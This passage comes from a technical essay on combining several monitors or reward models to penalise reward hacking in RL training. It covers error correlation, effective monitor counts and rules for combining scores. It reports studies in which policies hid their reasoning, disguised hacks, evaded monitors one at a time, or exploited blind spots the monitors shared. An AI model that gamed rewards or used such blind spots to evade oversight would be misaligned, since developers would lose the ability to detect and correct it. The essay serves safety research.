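Several small monitors may cost no more to run than one large one. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, Koran, Yun and colleagues (2026) built varied monitors from one small base model. Their best group of three improved detection 2.4 times as much as a baseline with the same computing budget. Jha reports, however, that even five varied monitors did not consistently beat a single monitor based on a much stronger model, GPT-5.1.

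Jha's own results look less favourable to groups of monitors, partly because Jha compared each group with its best member, a stricter test than Koran and colleagues' comparison with a standard single monitor. With Jha's prompts for Qwen3-8B, the best group scored 0.226, which is 52% higher than the standard prompt's 0.149, but the best single prompt scored 0.228. A developer who can identify the best monitor gains little from adding the others, but one who can't may still do better with a group than with a monitor chosen arbitrarily.

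The pattern was similar across all 24 of Jha's models. The best monitor scored 0.803 alone, and the best pair scored 0.808 even when Jha picked it using the test results. When Jha chose groups on one set of backdoors and tested them on another, the best single monitor scored 0.733 and the best group 0.723. Three monitors chosen only because they disagreed scored 0.068, close to guessing. Weak monitors often disagree because each is wrong about different programs, so a developer who selects only for disagreement will tend to pick bad monitors.

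A majority vote among many models can fail even when one of them is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so that answer got many votes. In a bundle that penalises a response when any monitor flags it, a lone correct flag could not be outvoted, but every monitor's false alarms would also lead to penalties.

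These tests all used fixed collections of questions or programs, which may undervalue an unusual monitor. Suppose a monitor catches a kind of hack that all the others miss, but that hack makes up only 0.5% of the collection. Adding the monitor barely changes the detection score. During training, however, that kind of hack could become the most common, just as exploiting the faults that Egashira and colleagues planted in their checker became common once the policy found them. Fixed tests are therefore more reliable for identifying weak monitors than redundant ones.

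The evidence favours starting with the most capable judge available and improving its prompt. In Wong and colleagues' training runs, the more capable judges lost the least accuracy. Additional monitors are most likely to be worth adding if they read evidence that the judge doesn't. A second judge that reads the same text is a poorer choice, because judges that weren't used in training also lost accuracy.

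### When hiding costs more than honest work

Using monitors with different blind spots helps only if it makes evasion less rewarding or harder to learn. Disguising a hack can lower the policy's reward, either because the hack then fails more often or because hiding it from one monitor causes another to flag it. A disguise can also be hard to learn, because training can't reinforce it until the policy happens to produce one that works.

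*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that sufficiently strong and diverse monitors may be hard enough to evade that training against them is safe. The aim is to choose monitors so that the easiest ways to get past one are easy for another to catch. The essay suggests mixing monitors of activations, reasoning and outputs, using both the policy's own base model and others as monitors, and prompting monitors to look for different things.

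Part of the argument is that the monitors in earlier failures were unusually easy to evade. When Baker and colleagues penalised suspicious reasoning in 2025, their monitor did not see the policy's actions, such as its edits to the code. In a comment on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a forum post about the experiment, Josh Levy points out that the policy could therefore avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the hack, whether or not it stopped hacking. Continuing to hack was easier and kept the reward. Levy thinks the policy would almost certainly have stopped hacking if the monitor had also seen the actions. Baker and colleagues had left the actions out to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation, and noted that it may be more natural to show the monitor everything.

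Levy is right that the design did not constrain the actions, but "almost certainly" is too strong. The judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments saw the complete code, including the function that replaced the tests, and the policy still learned to get hacks past it. Levy also concedes that seeing the action may not be enough in general. An action can be a short instruction that follows a long chain of reasoning and doesn't show whether the choice was honest.

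The essay's other evidence is better support for strong monitors than for diverse ones. It describes an experiment by the research organisation FAR on the accuracy of one kind of monitor, a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, policies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time, but when it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. The most direct evidence for diversity is Anthropic's finding that an output monitor and a reasoning monitor together were harder for a model to evade than either one alone. Several commenters object that a developer who trains against every available monitor has none left to check whether the policy became honest.

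### Rewards that conflict

Whether hiding lowers a model's reward depends on how the monitor's penalty interacts with the rest of the reward. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, propose a way to predict this before training. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, which favours whatever computation produces a good result, and a part that depends only on the written reasoning, which favours certain text. They then ask whether text that scores well can also describe the computation honestly.

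- The two rewards are in conflict if text with a high reasoning reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. An example is a task where cheating passes the tests but the policy loses reward for writing about cheating.
- They are orthogonal if some text can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal to the tests, since the policy can still announce in capitals that it is about to cheat.
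- They are aligned if text with a high reasoning reward makes the policy do computations that improve the output. A reward for logically sound steps in a derivation can work this way.

Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would make the reasoning less informative to a monitor, that orthogonal ones would have no effect, and that aligned ones would help. They tested this on two tasks. In one, a model planted backdoors in code while a monitor looked for reasoning about backdoors. In the other, the model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. For each task, they trained models against several reasoning rewards, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt.

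Monitoring continued to work under the orthogonal and aligned rewards but stopped working well under the conflicting ones. One conflicting reward, a penalty for long reasoning on the coin task, had nothing to do with misbehaviour but led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. A developer choosing a bundle therefore needs to check both the monitors and the ordinary parts of the reward for conflicts.

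The conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to write down the reasoning they actually use, which takes a lot of training pressure to overcome. This is some of the best evidence that hiding reasoning is hard to learn. But the models did overcome the tendency, so the difficulty may only delay hiding in a long training run. The argument also holds only if the model needs written reasoning to do the task. Wong and colleagues' policy replaced the tests without writing any reasoning, so a reasoning monitor would have had nothing to check.

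The same definitions help explain what a second monitor can do. Suppose a policy loses reward for writing about cheating. If it can solve a problem honestly, it can describe its solution openly and still pass the tests, so the two rewards need not conflict. They conflict when it can pass only by cheating. Adding an output monitor that reads the code removes this conflict for the cheats it catches, because they no longer earn reward, but the policy still gains by hiding its reasoning about the cheats it misses. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test combinations of monitors, but their framework suggests choosing an output monitor that catches the cheats the policy would otherwise have a reason to conceal.

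### Whether training finds the cheaper option

Even if honest work would get more reward than any disguised hack, the policy may not learn it. The forum essay describes training against a monitor as moving the policy roughly to the nearest behaviour that the monitor accepts. In the author's hopeful version, the hacks that escape every monitor are far from anything the policy already does, so the policy reaches honest behaviour first. This picture is hypothetical, and no experiment in the essay measures such distances.

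The nearest acceptable behaviour could also be a disguised hack. If the penalty adds up the monitors' scores, a hack that fools one of three monitors earns more reward than a hack that fools none. The policy can then learn to evade the monitors one at a time, without having to find a complete disguise in a single step. Honest work may have no such rewarded intermediate stages, because a half-finished program usually fails the tests.

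Training also can't reinforce a solution that the policy never writes. If an honest attempt at a problem succeeds 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no honest success. In those groups, a disguised hack gets the highest reward, even if an honest solution would have gotten more. The spread of sycophancy in Wong and colleagues' medical task showed that a higher reward for honest work isn't enough.

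Better monitors can't change this, which is another reason to train on easier problems. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time instead of 1%, only about 3% of groups contain no honest success.

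## Measuring how independent the monitors are

To find out which monitors will fail together, a developer has to compare their errors on the same responses, because their base models and prompts alone aren't enough to tell. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out which part of those errors remains after averaging and how far a search for high scores can exploit it. Their mathematics covers monitors whose graded scores are averaged.

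### Quality, offset and error

Afrin and Shihab write about judges that score quality, but a misbehaviour monitor fits the same scheme if its score counts as negative quality. They put all $J$ monitors on a common scale and split monitor $j$'s score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality. The offset $b_j$ is the amount by which the monitor overrates or underrates every response to that prompt. The error $e_j$ varies between responses and averages zero over the policy's responses to the prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the offset cancels out. The policy can still gain from the error, for example by writing neat comments if a monitor overrates code that has them.

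Suppose that each monitor's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two monitors' errors is $\rho$. The average error $\bar e$ combines $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

The $1/J$ term shrinks as the developer adds monitors, but the other term approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. Fully independent monitors would have an average error with variance $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of monitors:

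$$J_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.6, five monitors count as 5/3.4, or 1.47, independent monitors, and twenty count as 20/12.4, or 1.61. The effective number stays below $1/\rho$, which is 1.67 here, however many monitors the developer adds. Halving the correlation to 0.3 would raise the effective number more than adding fifteen monitors would, since five would then count as 2.27.

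### How far a search can exploit the error

The variance describes typical responses, but training favours unusual ones with high scores. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simpler kind of selection, in which the policy writes $K$ candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. They assume the tails of the average error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Apart from the offset, the bundle then overrates the chosen response by an average of at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

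The proof is short. The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, and for any positive number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \bar e_k\Big]\le\frac{1}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\bar e_k}\big]\le\frac{\log K}{t}+\frac{tv}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest when $t=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals the bound. The table gives the bound for 1,000 candidates when each monitor's error has variance 1.

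| Monitors | Average correlation | Effective number | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.47 | 3.07 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.61 | 2.93 |

The bound also shows how much search a bundle can offset. In a search over 1,000 candidates, five independent monitors have the same bound as one monitor in a search over four. If the five monitors have a correlation of 0.6, their bound is the same as for one monitor in a search over about 110 candidates.

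Actual overrating can be much lower than the bound. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of bundle size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed errors and 50,000 prompts in each. The average overrating of the chosen response never exceeded 56% of its bound. The chosen response needs a high total score, which depends on real quality as well as error, so it often isn't the response with the largest error.

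They also tested reward models, which predict human preferences, on responses from two small language models. A bundle of four reward models from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidate responses to choose from, using the bundle instead of a single reward model reduced how much the chosen response was overrated from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, on a standardised scale. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They tested only one bundle of four, so the choice of members may explain part of the improvement.

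A second test avoided that problem by comparing all 31 possible combinations of five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers. Averaging all five raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. With 32 candidate answers per problem, about 37% of the test problems had at least one correct candidate, but the average of all five picked a correct answer on only 10%, so it still chose a wrong answer on most of the problems it could have got right.

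### Why disagreement misses shared error

Without reliable labels, a developer might take agreement between monitors as a sign that they are accurate. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the variance of the monitors' scores around their mean for one response. True quality drops out when the mean is subtracted, and so does any error that all the monitors share. If the monitors have the same offset for each prompt, the expected disagreement is

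$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

If five monitors' errors each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the expected disagreement is 0.32 and the variance of the average error is 0.68. Five independent monitors with error variance 0.4 would disagree just as much, but the variance of their average error would be only 0.08. To tell the two sets apart, the developer would need to know how far the scores are from true quality.

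More sophisticated statistics can't solve this problem if they use only the scores. Let $h(x,y)$ be any property of a response that averages zero for each prompt, such as how much longer it is than usual. Define an alternative true quality $q'=q+h$ and alternative errors $e'_j=e_j-h$. Then

$$q'+b_j+e'_j=(q+h)+b_j+(e_j-h)=r_j.$$

Every score is unchanged, so any calculation from the scores gives the same result in both cases, but the average error is $\bar e$ in one and $\bar e-h$ in the other. So we can't tell from the scores whether longer responses are better or all the monitors overrate length. For the same reason, a penalty on disagreement can't remove an error that all the monitors share.

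Knowing more about the responses can partly overcome this limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it can be far too low, because two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one are wrong without contradicting themselves. After correcting for a tendency to answer yes, the method caught 30–78% of the false statements that two models' written answers both accepted, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5–77%. A monitor trained to be consistent would contradict itself less often, even if it made just as many errors.

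### Comparing monitors with a reference

To measure shared error fully, a developer needs a reference for true quality, such as hidden tests, human labels or a judge outside the bundle. Suppose the reference gives $\tilde q=q+\eta$, where its error $\eta$ has variance $\tau^2$. Subtracting the reference and the offset from a monitor's score leaves $e_j-\eta$ instead of $e_j$. The same $\eta$ enters every monitor's measured error, so it looks like an error they share. If $\eta$ is independent of the monitors' errors, it adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and covariance of the measured errors.

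Error in the reference can make monitors look much less independent than they are. Five independent monitors, each with error variance 1, have an effective number of 5. If the reference's error also has variance 1, each measured variance is 2 and each covariance is 1. The measured correlation is then 0.5, which reduces the measured effective number to 1.67.

Afrin and Shihab remove this false shared error with a second reference. They subtract one reference from one copy of the scores and the other from a second copy, then calculate the covariance between the two sets of results:

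$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_i-\eta_1,\;e_j-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

The other terms vanish if the references' errors are independent of each other and of the monitors' errors. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with a single reference with error variance 1, and 0.623 with two references.

Two such references are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that were outside the bundle and came from different families. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the measured quality of a bundle could depend heavily on which model the developer used as the reference. Combining an exact checker with a judge is more promising than using two judges, but many tasks have no exact checker. The effective number of about 1.5 for the four reward models came from a single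 reference, so it may be too low.

A reference judge from outside the bundle can hide shared error as well as create it. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the monitors, those mistakes cancel in the subtraction. When Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to the judges' own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

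### Measured correlations between language models

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Their results for 130 models match an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that better models share more mistakes, even when they come from different developers.

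Several studies report error correlations that give an effective number directly. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another and which of two responses is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) also had judges choose between two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors in probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These forecasts are graded scores, like those in Afrin and Shihab's analysis.

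| Source | Models compared | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine judges, sentence task | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Kohli | The same nine, choosing between responses | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier and five open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.83 |
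| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.18 |

Adding judges helped little in Kohli's tests. On the sentence task, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and adding more with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families gave the equivalent of only 1.93 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

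The most accurate judges in the table have some of the most correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Combining frontier models with small open-weight ones raised the effective number to 3.83, but the majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. The effective number therefore measures independence but doesn't show which bundle is best.

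Wrong labels may also inflate correlations between accurate judges. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges' real errors are independent. If each judge matches the labels 92% of the time, their measured correlation is about 0.32, because most of the errors they appear to share are mistakes in the labels. If each matches 63% of the time, the correlation is about 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation between their open-weight judges, but that test is weak evidence about the frontier judges. Kohli avoided the newer version of the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues used because language models had helped produce some of its labels.

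Probes also make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 open-weight models to recognise false statements and found an average error correlation of 0.28 between models, compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false statements, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers, but the probes' rate was lower because they were more accurate. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These pairs used the same kind of evidence from different models, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from pairing a probe with a judge that reads text.

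### Training changes the correlation

A correlation describes errors on a particular set of responses. Reinforcement learning changes which responses the policy writes, so a correlation measured before training may not hold later. Suppose five monitors each have an independent error with variance 1, they also all overrate one kind of hack by 3 points, and training makes this hack more common.

| Share of responses with the hack | Average correlation | Effective number |
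|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 |

Before training, the monitors look almost independent because the hack is rare. The correlation between them peaks when half of the responses contain the hack, then falls. Once every response contains it, the monitors overrate all of them by the same amount, and this constant offset doesn't affect the correlation. A developer who measured only before and after training would conclude that the monitors had stayed independent throughout.

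Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that use earlier scores to choose later candidates. The extension requires that the errors still average zero and have equally light tails, whatever the search has already found. They note that training can break this condition by shifting the policy towards responses that the monitors score wrongly. The bound can therefore help when choosing among a fixed number of candidates, but it doesn't guarantee how a trained policy will behave.

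Changing the task can also reveal shared failures without any training. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when the answers were multiple-choice, but all of them failed on 10 questions (12.7%) when they had to write their own answers. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the difference, since the more models there are, the more likely it is that at least one picks the right option by chance. Even so, the multiple-choice results alone would have been misleading about how the models performed when writing answers.

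### Average correlation can hide joint failures

Even on a fixed set of responses, the average correlation doesn't determine how often all the monitors fail together. Suppose that three monitors each miss half of the hacks and that the misses of any two are uncorrelated, so the effective number is 3. If every hack escapes either exactly two monitors or none, and the four possible patterns are equally common, no hack escapes all three. If every hack instead escapes either exactly one monitor or all three, again with four equally common patterns, a quarter of the hacks escape all three.

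Chen proved that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models and measured its effect on 67 of them. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%. A simpler version predicted joint failures correctly for pairs of models but underestimated them by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67, so the underestimate grew with the number of models. Seventeen questions are too few for a precise estimate, and an error in the answer key would make every model seem to fail that question.

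The average correlation can fall, and the effective number rise, while decisions get worse. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues changed some reference labels in a set of examples so that judges with a similar bias tended to be wrong together. When they changed 20% of the labels, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number calculated from it rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet only 79% of the decisions with the strongest majorities were right, compared with 90% when they changed 5% of the labels.

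A developer should therefore also count how many known hacks escape every monitor. This requires many examples, because a small sample can easily contain no such hacks by luck. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one hack in 1,000 escapes every monitor, the developer needs about 3,000 independent labelled hacks, each caught by at least one monitor. The result applies only to the kinds of hacks in the sample, so the developer has to repeat the count as training produces new kinds.

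## Combining several scores into one

After choosing the monitors and measuring how their errors overlap, a developer has to combine their scores into the single number $M$ in the training objective. The main question is how much one monitor's high score should count when the others' scores are low. The rules below suit monitors that look for the same misbehaviour. Scores for different properties, such as accuracy and style, also need weights.

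### The rules on one table of scores

Let $m_j$ be the score from monitor $j$, where 0 means no sign of misbehaviour and 1 a very strong sign, and let $J$ be the number of monitors. The common rules are:

- The mean, $M=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j m_j$.
- The median, which is the middle score after sorting.
- The highest score, $M=\max_j m_j$. Research on reward models usually scores quality instead of misbehaviour, so it takes the lowest reward. This is the same rule, since the most suspicious monitor is the one that would give the lowest reward.
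- The mean with a disagreement penalty, $M=\bar m+c\,s$, where $\bar m$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. For rewards, the penalty is subtracted. Some versions use the variance $s^2$ instead of $s$.
- A vote, where $M$ is 1 if at least $k$ monitors flag the response and 0 otherwise. With $k=1$, any flag counts. With $k$ above $J/2$, most monitors have to agree.

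The table applies these rules to five invented responses, with $c=1$ and a flag for any score of at least 0.5.

| Response | Five monitors' scores | Mean | Median | Highest | Mean plus $s$ | Any flag | Most flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack that one monitor detects | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
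| Hack that three monitors detect | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| Hack with five middling scores | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack in a shared blind spot | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ most on the hack that only one monitor detects. On the coding task described earlier, where a hack earns 3.5 before a penalty of weight 3, it would earn 3.2 under the median, 2.72 under the mean and 0.8 under the highest score. The median ignores the lone detection, which protects the bundle from one broken monitor but also wastes a monitor that detects something the others can't. An honest response that one monitor wrongly flags could have the same five scores, so all of these rules would treat the two cases the same. To separate them, the developer would have to know which monitor to trust on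 that kind of response.

Voting discards the most information. Neither voting rule penalizes the hack with five middling scores, although its mean score is higher than the mean for the hack with one strong detection. The hack in the shared blind spot does well under every rule. Under the highest-score rule, it would earn more than the honest solution, 3.2 against 2.9, because one monitor gave the honest solution a score of 0.2.

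All of these rules except the vote need scores on a common scale. Suppose monitor A gives two responses 0.2 and 0.6, and monitor B gives them 0.3 and 0.1. Taking the maximum gives 0.3 and 0.6, so the second response looks worse. If monitor B added 0.5 to every score, the maximums would be 0.8 and 0.6, and the first response would look worse. The difference between the two means would stay at 0.10, because a constant offset raises both means equally.

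Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this problem in reward models trained on pairs of responses. This training fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so two reward models can agree on every comparison while one scores everything 10 points higher. The minimum of their scores would then nearly always come from the other model. The researchers added a training term that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

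Differences in spread are harmful even when the scores are averaged, because the monitor with the widest range of scores dominates the average. *EvoLM* (2026) compared several ways to combine five small judges when training a policy. The policy trained with a single judge scored 69.3% on average, and those trained with five judges scored 66.2–67.7%. The paper suggests that mismatched scales are the likely cause. Three of the five judges had only about a billion parameters, so poor judging may also explain part of the drop.

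### What a vote costs

If three monitors each wrongly flag 5% of good responses, and their false alarms are independent, at least one monitor will flag $1-0.95^3$, or 14.3%, of good responses. With five monitors, the figure is 22.6%. Requiring at least two of three monitors to agree reduces the three-monitor rate from 14.3% to 0.7%, but a hack then needs to evade two monitors instead of three.

The next table compares these rules for three monitors that each catch 70% of hacks. It includes the earlier example in which all three share a blind spot covering 20% of hacks. The gap is Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate.

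| Rule | Good responses flagged | Hacks flagged, independent misses | Gap | Hacks flagged, shared blind spot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 70% | 0.65 | 70% | 0.65 |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 97.3% | 0.83 | 79.8% | 0.66 |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 78.4% | 0.78 | 76.6% | 0.76 |

When the monitors' misses are independent, counting any flag gives the largest gap. With the shared blind spot, counting any flag is barely better than using one monitor, because the two extra monitors add false alarms but few new detections. The majority vote keeps most of its advantage. If the monitors also tend to wrongly flag the same good responses, counting any flag adds fewer false alarms than the table shows.

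These figures describe the policy before training. A majority vote gives full reward to every hack that only one monitor detects, and training will make those hacks more common if the policy can repeat them. So the rule with the best initial gap can still be easier to evade.

A developer could keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by setting each of the three monitors to a false-positive rate of 1.7%, but the monitors can then miss many more hacks. Wong and colleagues found that penalties with low weights and low recall did not reduce hacking.

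### Between the mean and the worst case

The mean and the highest score are the two ends of a continuous range. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers everything between them. For misbehaviour scores it reads

$$M_\tau=\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{m_j/\tau}\Big).$$

In the derivation, an adversary can shift weight from the less suspicious monitors to the more suspicious ones, but incurs a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal. The number $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. When $\tau$ is very high, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the most suspicious monitor. For the hack that one monitor detects, $M_\tau$ is 0.32 when $\tau=1$, 0.59 when $\tau=0.2$ and 0.82 when $\tau=0.05$, compared with a mean of 0.26 and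 a highest score of 0.9.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean plus the variance divided by $2\tau$. This justifies the disagreement penalty, but only under that assumption. For the same hack at $\tau=0.05$, the variance version gives 0.26 + 10 × 0.1024, or 1.28, although no monitor gave a score above 0.9. A strong disagreement penalty can therefore punish a response more than the highest monitor score would justify.

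The variance is also hard to estimate from a few monitors. With five, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. They say that the mean is nearly optimal when a strong KL penalty already keeps the policy close to its starting point, and that the minimum reward suits cases where a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong.

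The derivation treats the spread of scores as a measure of how uncertain the true reward is. That assumption is doubtful when the models are similar. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors, perhaps because all the members came from the same language model.

### Conservative rules against random errors

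Most experiments on these rules use reward models and study overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test.

Coste and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They used it to label the better response in each pair of a large dataset, and in one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data, with 44 million parameters each in most experiments. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter language model.

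In one set of experiments, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. With noisy labels, picking by the mean score led to overoptimization, but picking by the minimum score or by the mean minus a variance penalty did not. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

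Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n selection. Coste and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO developed. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that quality fell. One likely reason reinforcement learning was harder is that it can move the policy to responses that the original policy would almost never produce, whereas best-of-n selection can only choose among responses that the original policy writes.

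The researchers also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance in their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. This is consistent with the policy finding responses that some reward models overrated and others didn't. Going from three reward models to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

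### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles and real preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one, like those of Coste and colleagues.

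The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more when picking the best of many responses. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant answers.

For the largest reward models, the researchers used a still larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. The ensembles in these comparisons took the mean of their members' scores.

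| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five reward models with different pretraining | 90% |

More than half of the gain came from varying the pretraining. Few developers can afford to pretrain a model five times for this purpose, but judges from different companies offer a similar kind of variety at lower cost.

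The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the minimum was generally worse than the others, and conservative rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on summaries. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell for many of the single reward models and ensembles with shared pretraining. For ensembles with varied pretraining, they fell only when the reward models were the smallest size.

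But several hacks did not show up in the average scores. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. Raters had shown no preference for lists, which appeared about equally often in preferred and rejected answers. Under the ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original text, although raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

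No combination rule could have prevented these hacks, because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but poorly for responses far from that data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward producing such responses.

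### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

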